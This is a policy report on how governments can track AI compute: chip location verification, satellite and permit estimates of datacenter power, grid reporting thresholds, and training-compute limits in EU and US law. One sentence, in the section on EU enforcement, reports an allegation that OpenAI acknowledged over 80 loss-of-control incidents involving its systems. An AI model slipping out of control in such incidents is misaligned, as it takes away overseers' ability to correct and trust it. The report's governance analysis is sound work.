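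Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be running cloud services for an American company or might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This objection has become more important since the November 2026 rule, which restricts who may use a chip as well as where it may go. To enforce the limits on users, BIS needs the customer records of the companies that rent out the chips.

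### The dispute over a legal requirement

Since May 2025 the debate has centred on the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters of advanced chips to use some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it with support from both parties. The original version would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Supporters of location checks say that BIS cannot reliably find out where chips go after the first export. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect check could show a small agency where to send its few investigators. That argument fits the evidence on undetected smuggling. Checking many exported chips would also give officials their first direct information about how many go missing.

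The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology lobby group, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to oppose the requirements, which they called "burdensome". They said the approach was untested and might cost too much and fail in its purpose, and they wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. The criticism was fair in that nobody had tried location checks on hundreds of thousands of chips owned by many companies. CSET's study has since answered part of it, though with a simulation rather than a trial.

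Nvidia has not endorsed the bill. But Reuters's *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had built software that could show which country a chip is in, and had demonstrated it privately. Installation would be optional. This weakens the claim that the technology isn't feasible, but it is weaker evidence that a compulsory system would work, since smugglers have no reason to install optional software.

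Nvidia's public concern is that customers abroad may come to see American chips as surveillance devices and turn to Huawei. Chinese authorities have questioned whether its chips are secure, and the company replied that they contain no kill switches or back doors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, responds that the bill forbids such features. But the sentence it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as a requirement for a kill switch, and does not by itself ban one.

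Privacy is a similar problem because a foreign company may not want a US agency to know where its computers are. Signal timing reveals a chip's approximate area, not its address, and does not expose the data the chip is processing. It may still conflict with some countries' laws. The version of the bill that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June would allow flexibility in countries whose laws protect data privacy or require data to stay within their borders.

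Beijing objects to the whole package of chip bills in Congress and has described them as a danger to world trade in technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes its main provisions in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, compared with 180 days in the 2025 bill. The mechanism could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits", so the law would not necessarily lead to signal timing. Rehman objects that useful inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites.

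It is also unclear who would choose the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for leaving the choice to companies, whereas Rehman reads the committee's version as leaving it to the Commerce Department. The text filed in June would allow the department to require companies to report to BIS whenever a check fails. Without that requirement, the results might never reach the officials who could act on them.

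Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always enacts. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include it and two other measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which aim to limit China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

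The two chambers then had to agree on a single text, which observers expected them to do in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time. It was still not certain that the final bill would include them. A year earlier, Congress had left another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the final defence bill, according to the US-China Business Council's summary, *2026 NDAA*.

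## Datacenters and electricity: satellite images, permits and grid records

A smuggler can move a few AI servers in a van, but running tens of thousands of chips in one place requires a large building and a substation. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the site also needs rows of cooling equipment. Most of the electrical and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The owner also has to deal with local authorities and usually a power company, both of which keep records.

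The most detailed public collection of this evidence is a database of large AI datacenters, which began with Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

### How Epoch AI finds a datacenter

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers usually start looking for datacenters in company announcements, news articles, social media posts and other databases. They learned of Amazon datacenters in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, for example. Knowing only the county, they searched satellite images of it for freshly cleared land, found several large buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for Meta's Prometheus datacenter in Ohio.

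From above, a datacenter looks much like a warehouse, with a large, flat, pale roof. Researchers tell the two apart by three kinds of equipment. Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, which usually burn diesel, stand in a row beside the building. In the United States, the substation that connects the site to the grid looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China it is often indoors.

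The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images, but each pixel is ten metres across. These images can show when builders cleared the land or put on a roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels 30 centimetres across or smaller.

They then look for permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American datacenter normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup power for the whole site, in which case the generators' total capacity is a rough measure of the site's peak demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI datacenters have much less backup power. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. But local governments differ in what they publish, and outside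 the United States there may be no permits online.

### From fans to chips

The researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and used them to build a statistical model. It predicts how much heat a cooling unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

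IT power is the power used by the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To estimate the power of the whole facility, the researchers multiply IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow through the towers, listed in a permit for the building, converts to about 212 MW.

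The next step is from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server and network overhead)

For chips from companies other than Nvidia, the overhead factor is 1.74, so a building with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1 kilowatt (kW) each.

The chips are indoors, so the researchers often have to guess which type a building contains. They assume that the owner installed whatever chips it had received about three months before. If Google opened a datacenter in early 2026, for example, they assume a mix of its two latest TPU models. Errors in the estimates of chip sales can therefore carry over into the estimates for datacenters. Some chip estimates are also based on datacenter data, such as Epoch AI's figures for the chips that xAI owns. The researchers say they leave such figures out of the calculation to avoid circular reasoning.

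### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true value is probably between about 71 and 140 MW. In two cases the researchers obtained a site's actual cooling capacity, and their estimates were almost perfect. In others they derived a figure from different evidence, such as the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. These checks probably make the model look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had found larger errors and then adjusted the model to fit the same data.

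Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Combining sources helps in estimating a datacenter's power. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses and Oracle owns, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW per building. The final estimate was 147 MW.

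Satellite images are better for estimating a datacenter's current capacity than for forecasting its future capacity. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Meta's Prometheus would pass 1 GW of total facility power in May 2026. Epoch AI's latest list gives the site 676 MW of IT power, or 0.8 to 0.95 GW for the whole facility with the usual overheads.

### Coverage and missing sites

The database has grown quickly. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported its coverage in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the September figures.

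| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13, all in the United States | About 15% |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | About 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The 90 percent interval for the December figure is 30 to 79 percent, because both the compute at the sites and the world total are estimates. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, 76 of the 96 sites listed on 18 November were operating and the other 20 were under construction.

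The database's largest known gap is datacenters under 100 MW. They attract less news coverage and are harder to spot in images, but Epoch AI thinks they could add up to a significant amount of compute. Such a site can still be large by the standards of AI regulation, since 100 MW is enough for about 70,000 H100s. The database also leaves out most datacenters that opened before 2024 and all projects that have not started construction.

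Even when researchers know a building's size and owner, they may not know who uses it, because AI developers' contracts with cloud companies are often secret. According to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), Anthropic had contracted for 15 GW of compute by October 2026, but only about 5.9 to 9.6 GW of that was tied to specific sites. A ministry that relied on satellite images would therefore know much more about the companies that own the datacenters Anthropic uses than about Anthropic itself.

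### Huawei's datacenter at Horinger

American datacenters are documented in permits, press releases and posts by their owners. Chinese companies disclose less, so China is a harder test of the method. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies the method to Huawei's Horinger campus, one of the largest in China by AI compute.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, so their size alone would have been misleading. The buildings in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space, so with so little cooling, these buildings are probably used for other work. That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment and an estimated 286 MW of IT power capacity.

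To find out which of the four buildings were running, the researchers looked for small signs of activity. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts" beside them. Satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade shows up in several places. By August 2026, three of the buildings showed signs of operating. The fourth was complete in September, according to a local government notice, and the researchers expected it to open in December.

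Estimating the compute inside required more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts only about 76 percent of the three working buildings' capacity, or 170 MW, which matches the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. It then assumes that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. These were mostly the Ascend 910C, which is about three-quarters as fast as an H100. The result is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 chips of an older model, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

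That range is wide but narrow enough for the intended comparison. Even its upper end is less than a tenth of the 1.475 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI now estimates for Colossus 2.

The study provides less evidence about whether outsiders could find a datacenter that China wanted to hide. Huawei had published documents about the campus, and officials held a ceremony when construction began. Cottier and Bye also searched the main Chinese datacenter hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a secret military facility might be outside those hubs, with its cooling equipment hidden.

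### Comparing company claims with images

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, follows construction from one satellite image to the next and compares it with company statements and permits. Its author, a trained image analyst, previously worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

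In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had begun building a 100 MW datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and a satellite image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the datacenter by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

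The other case is xAI's Colossus datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee. According to FAS, the company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Residents needed the permit as well as the photographs to show that xAI had exceeded its limit.

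A single official figure also helped narrow the power estimate for the Memphis site. Estimates from the cooling equipment alone ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The city's utility had stated that one of the substations would supply 150 MW, and the images showed another of roughly the same size, which suggested a total of about 300 MW. The utility later confirmed this.

FAS considers ordinary satellite images better for tracking construction than for finding unknown sites or monitoring finished ones. A completed datacenter's exterior changes little, and cars in the car park show only that staff are present. Clouds can also block the view for long periods in some regions. Governments can easily afford recent high-resolution images, which cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, but these are expensive for a residents' group.

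Thermal images could help with finished buildings because they record heat rather than reflected sunlight. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features as small as 3.5 metres. In principle, it could show whether a datacenter's chillers and substations are giving off heat. FAS suggests future research on this and gives no error margins. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones in some cases to determine when a site started operating.

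In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images show little about a datacenter's power consumption or the number and type of its chips. Later work suggests that they underestimated how much the images show about power, but they were largely right about chips, whose number and type analysts still have to infer from sales.

### Connection requests and utility bills

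Electricity records provide a separate check. Before a large datacenter can draw power from the grid, its developer has to request a connection and state how much power the site will need. The request may come years before construction, when satellite images can't yet show the datacenter.

Many requests for power never lead to a datacenter, since a developer can apply in several places and build in only one. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, describes attempts to weed out speculative projects with special tariffs for large customers, which can include deposits or minimum payments. But American utilities typically earn a return on the lines and power plants they build, which gives them a reason to welcome doubtful customers.

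The US Department of Energy raised the same problem in October 2026 with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sales between states. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the department wanted a way to "continuously track" whether each project opens or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. The aim was to make the customers responsible for new power plants pay for them. A government that wanted early warning of large AI projects would need much the same information.

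Once a datacenter is running, the utility measures and bills its electricity consumption. The utility is independent of the operator and has little reason to understate what it sold. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said publicly that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW. However, utilities do not usually publish individual customers' consumption, and a meter cannot distinguish AI chips from ordinary web servers.

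National totals are still estimates. The Congressional Research Service guide *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, updated in January 2026, gives about 176 terawatt-hours for US datacenters in 2023, which is 4.4 percent of the country's electricity and an average of 20 gigawatts. This figure covers all datacenters, including those that do no AI work, and was already more than two years old when the guide was updated.

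### Reporting rules and their cut-offs

The US government has long been able to request better figures. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how Congress responded to the energy shortages of the 1970s by creating the office that became the Energy Information Administration (EIA).

In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began three pilot surveys of datacenters, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, cooling systems and servers. EIA (2026) said in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that answers were voluntary. The agency planned to follow the pilots with a compulsory national survey, according to TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory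 Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands*.

The EIA proposed the national survey of datacenter energy use on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every datacenter designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. The agency expects about 1,400 responses a year, at a total cost to companies of about $1.2 million. It plans to begin in 2027. The proposal does not state whether companies would have to answer.

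The agency would publish only totals, under a federal law that protects the confidentiality of statistical surveys. That law generally bars agencies from using the answers for anything but statistics. An AI regulator could therefore learn how much power American datacenters use in total, but could not simply ask for one datacenter's answers.

Grid authorities want information about individual sites because a large datacenter that switches on or off suddenly can destabilise the network. In July, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reported that PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, wanted a register of large users whose power it could reduce during shortages. FERC has since approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to such a register, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026).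 The same report describes a bill that Congress passed on 1 December, which would add computing sites to an existing EIA form.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, uses a higher cut-off, covering new connections of 75 MW or more. A developer must describe its backup generators and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to change or withdraw this one. The disclosures should expose some duplicate requests, but not those in other states.

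The European Union has required energy reports from datacenters since 2024, and devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power* puts the United States about two years behind. The EU's limit is also much lower than the US one. Its Energy Efficiency Directive applies to datacenters with at least 500 kW of IT power, but exempts those that serve only defence or civil protection.

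| Rule | Smallest site covered | Main purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 0.5 MW of IT power | Energy efficiency | In force |
| EIA survey | 1 MW of IT power | National statistics | Proposed |
| Register of large users in PJM | 50 MW | Reliable supply | Approved by FERC |
| Standard from the grid reliability body NERC | 50 MW, connected at 100 kilovolts or more | Reliable supply | Proposed to FERC |
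| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Planning and reliable supply | In force |

None of these rules is designed to reveal what the computers are doing. Their thresholds suit the power system, where a 40 MW customer is minor, but a site that size could hold 28,000 H100s. A company could also stay off a register by building two 45 MW sites instead of one 90 MW site. The EIA's definition partly guards against this by treating buildings that share power and cooling as one facility, but it would not combine sites in different towns.

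### Power that never crosses the grid

Datacenter developers increasingly build their own power plants, often because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. Engineers call this power "behind the meter" because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. If a campus needs 300 MW and its own turbines produce 260 MW, the utility sells it only 40 MW. A register based on grid purchases would list this very large datacenter as a medium-sized customer, or leave it out.

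In October 2026 the Better Data Center Project counted 177 GW of gas plants that developers planned to build for their own datacenters in the United States, enough to power 65 percent of American homes. The planned capacity is almost nine times the total capacity of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, so developers may never build much of it.

The Better Data Center Project estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 GW, or roughly a quarter, of the power at the American sites where Anthropic has contracted for compute. Even perfect utility records would therefore omit about a quarter of those sites' combined consumption.

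On-site power plants leave other evidence, as the turbines in Memphis did. Such plants need air quality permits and fuel, and their exhaust stacks are visible from above. Epoch AI finds that nearly all datacenters with their own power eventually connect to the grid. To learn a datacenter's total electricity consumption, an energy ministry would have to combine the utility's figures with the environmental regulator's, or ask the datacenter directly, as the EIA might in its survey.

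### From megawatts to a training run

Suppose an official learns that a datacenter has 100 MW of IT power and wants to know how long it would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, a compute threshold used in some laws.

An H100 needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and network, so 100 MW can run about 70,000 of them. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of full speed, the site would perform

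70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

It would reach 10²⁶ in about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, which has newer chips, runs 1.019 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW of IT power, or about 0.8 kW each. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so at this efficiency 100 MW would run about 50,000 of them, which would finish in 23 days. The table repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's estimates for two other sites.

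| Hardware | Power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in 100 MW | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1.4 kW | 70,000 | 41 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 0.8 kW | 124,000 | 23 days |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana | 1.3 kW | 79,000 | 37 days |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 2.1 kW | 48,000 | 61 days |

An official who didn't know which chips were inside could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 2.5. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which would roughly halve all these times. Cooling would lengthen them, because a utility's figure of 100 MW includes it. If the whole facility needs 1.4 times as much power as its computers, only 71 MW reaches them, and the H100s would take 58 days.

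Power is more useful for setting an upper limit on how much computation a site can do. If a 100 MW site with Abilene's hardware ran every chip at its full 8-bit speed for a year, it would perform about 8 × 10²⁷ operations, so a developer's claim to have completed a run of 10²⁸ operations there within a year would be false. But the limit for a given amount of power rises as chips improve. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single datacenter has doubled every ten months since 2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven. At those rates, the power record quadruples in 20 months while the compute record grows about sevenfold.

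A site that could reach 10²⁶ operations in 23 days may never have attempted a training run of that size. It could have spent that time answering customers' questions, testing hundreds of small models or running a mixture of jobs for different tenants, and the electricity bill might be the same. Satellite images would not distinguish these uses either, because the cooling fans run in every case. An official would need records from the developer or from the company that runs the chips.

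## Training runs: compute thresholds and company reports

The AI developer using a datacenter knows what the computers there are doing, while power companies and satellite analysts can't tell. The developer also knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. European and American lawmakers have therefore written compute thresholds into their rules. A developer whose training run passes a threshold has extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks or publishing a safety plan.

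Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists, while a training run's FLOP total is available in advance. That total is also roughly proportional to the cost of the run, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the compute for a language model from two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

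Parameters are the connection strengths that make up the model's weights. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter for every token.

Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

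6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but well under half of California's, which is 10²⁶.

Chip records allow a second estimate. Meta reported using about 30.8 million hours of H100 time for this model. At 40 percent of full speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, which gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates differ by 17 percent. An inspector with the chip records could therefore catch a developer that reported a tenth of its real compute, but not one that underreported by 10 percent to stay below a threshold.

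By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours, or roughly $14 million if an hour costs $2. A run of 10²⁶ would cost ten times as much. These estimates exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all its parameters would wrongly give 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

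The formula also covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, the model writes many answers and the training software rewards the good ones. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more. If Meta had trained its 405-billion-parameter model this way on a trillion tokens, it would have added 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 9 percent of the pre-training total. California's law counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards the total, and the EU's total is also cumulative.

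### The rules in Europe and the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. As Ansari describes, the order also covered computing clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second and had very fast internal networks. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed on 16-bit numbers, and at full speed they would complete 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

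Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations in training a model, or of learning that it will. The Act then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute would indicate. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

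California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires yearly independent audits.

| Rule | Who is covered | Who measures the compute | What the developer reports | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
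|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Runs above 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Large runs, clusters and safety tests, to the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, from the developer's reports | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Developer | Notice to the Commission, risk assessments and serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | In force |
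| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | A public safety framework, and incidents within 15 days | State officials; the attorney general can sue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Developer | A public safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | State officials | Takes effect in January 2027 |
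| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Developer | Similar to California | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Revenue is easier to verify than compute because accountants and tax officials already examine it. But a well-funded start-up could train a very large model before it has any revenue.

In every row, the developer measures its own compute. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check the figures or detect runs that a developer had left out. The UK relies on voluntary agreements to test models. The Danish tax experiment found most cheating in self-reported information like this. However, a large AI developer has employees who could expose a false figure, and California's law protects those who report serious dangers.

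The EU has the strongest powers to follow up. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

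Regulators need staff and a reason to ask before they can use these powers. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of a serious OpenAI incident in July from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Companies can disclose much more when they are required to answer than they do voluntarily. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators after disclosing 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

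### How many models cross each line

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. That year it forecast about ten models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Any count for late 2026 would also be an estimate, because the leading American developers rarely publish their models' parameter and token counts. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would give an official count for the 10²⁵ threshold.

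Thresholds also become outdated quickly. If the compute used for leading models doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold that only the largest developer can reach will soon cover many of its competitors. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for updating it automatically.

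Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower the threshold. Regulators who want a manageable list of companies would therefore raise it, while those who want to catch every model of a given ability would lower it.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, criticized the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often beat older large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released seven months earlier and has more than twenty times as many parameters. By the formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, about a fifth of the 4 × 10²⁴ used for Falcon 180B.

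Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a model after training by giving it tools or more computing time for each answer. She proposed keeping thresholds but adjusting them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but thought regulators should use it to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Regulators could then test those models and drop the duties for any that proved harmless. Heim and Koessler thought compute alone should not determine what safety measures a model needs.

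A false alarm is therefore a small burden if a developer whose model crosses the threshold only has to send a notice and allow some tests, but a much larger one if the developer has to stop training. A dangerous model that stays below the threshold is a problem in either case, because the threshold gives the regulator no reason to test it.

Developers could also avoid a compute threshold by training just below it. If the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a developer could plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ and lose almost nothing in quality. The incentive is weaker at 10²⁶, where the chips alone cost over $100 million and the paperwork adds little to the total cost.

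### Evidence since 2024: data, reinforcement learning and inference

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much methods improved between 2019 and 2025. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year, trained models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, developers in 2025 needed about 1/44 as much compute as in 2019 for the same performance.

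At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 2025 would match a run of 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations using 2019 methods. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the gains at large scale may differ. Still, the results support Hooker's argument, and most of the improvement came from data, which a FLOP count does not measure.

Reinforcement learning has changed the relationship further. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the gain in o3, a reasoning model, came from reinforcement learning.

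The industry as a whole shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It also found, in a separate analysis, that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, though a fourth showed no acceleration. Reinforcement learning, reasoning and heavier use of compute per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so these comparisons can't separate their effects.

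No training threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model with 405 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it generates. A short answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The longer answer may solve a problem that the short one can't. Both use the same weights, and the developer reports the same number to the regulator.

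All this makes a FLOP total a poor measure of a model's ability, but it matters less when the total is used only as a filter, at least for the largest companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train at a scale that should exceed any of these thresholds, whichever methods they use. The filter works worst for a developer like DeepSeek, whose V3 model competed with leading American models even though its training compute was a third of the EU threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would have to find it by other means.

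### A seven-fold acceleration in pre-training loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of its progress. Pre-training loss is a score for how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better:

loss = average of −log(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50 percent.

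Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The typical probability the models gave the right token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period (from 50 to 51 percent, for example) and by about 17 percent a year in the second.

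If OpenAI's compute grew steadily throughout, a regulator that watched FLOP totals would have missed this acceleration. But compute may not have grown steadily. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used the much larger supply of chips it had built up in the meantime. FLOP totals would have reflected at least the increased use of chips.

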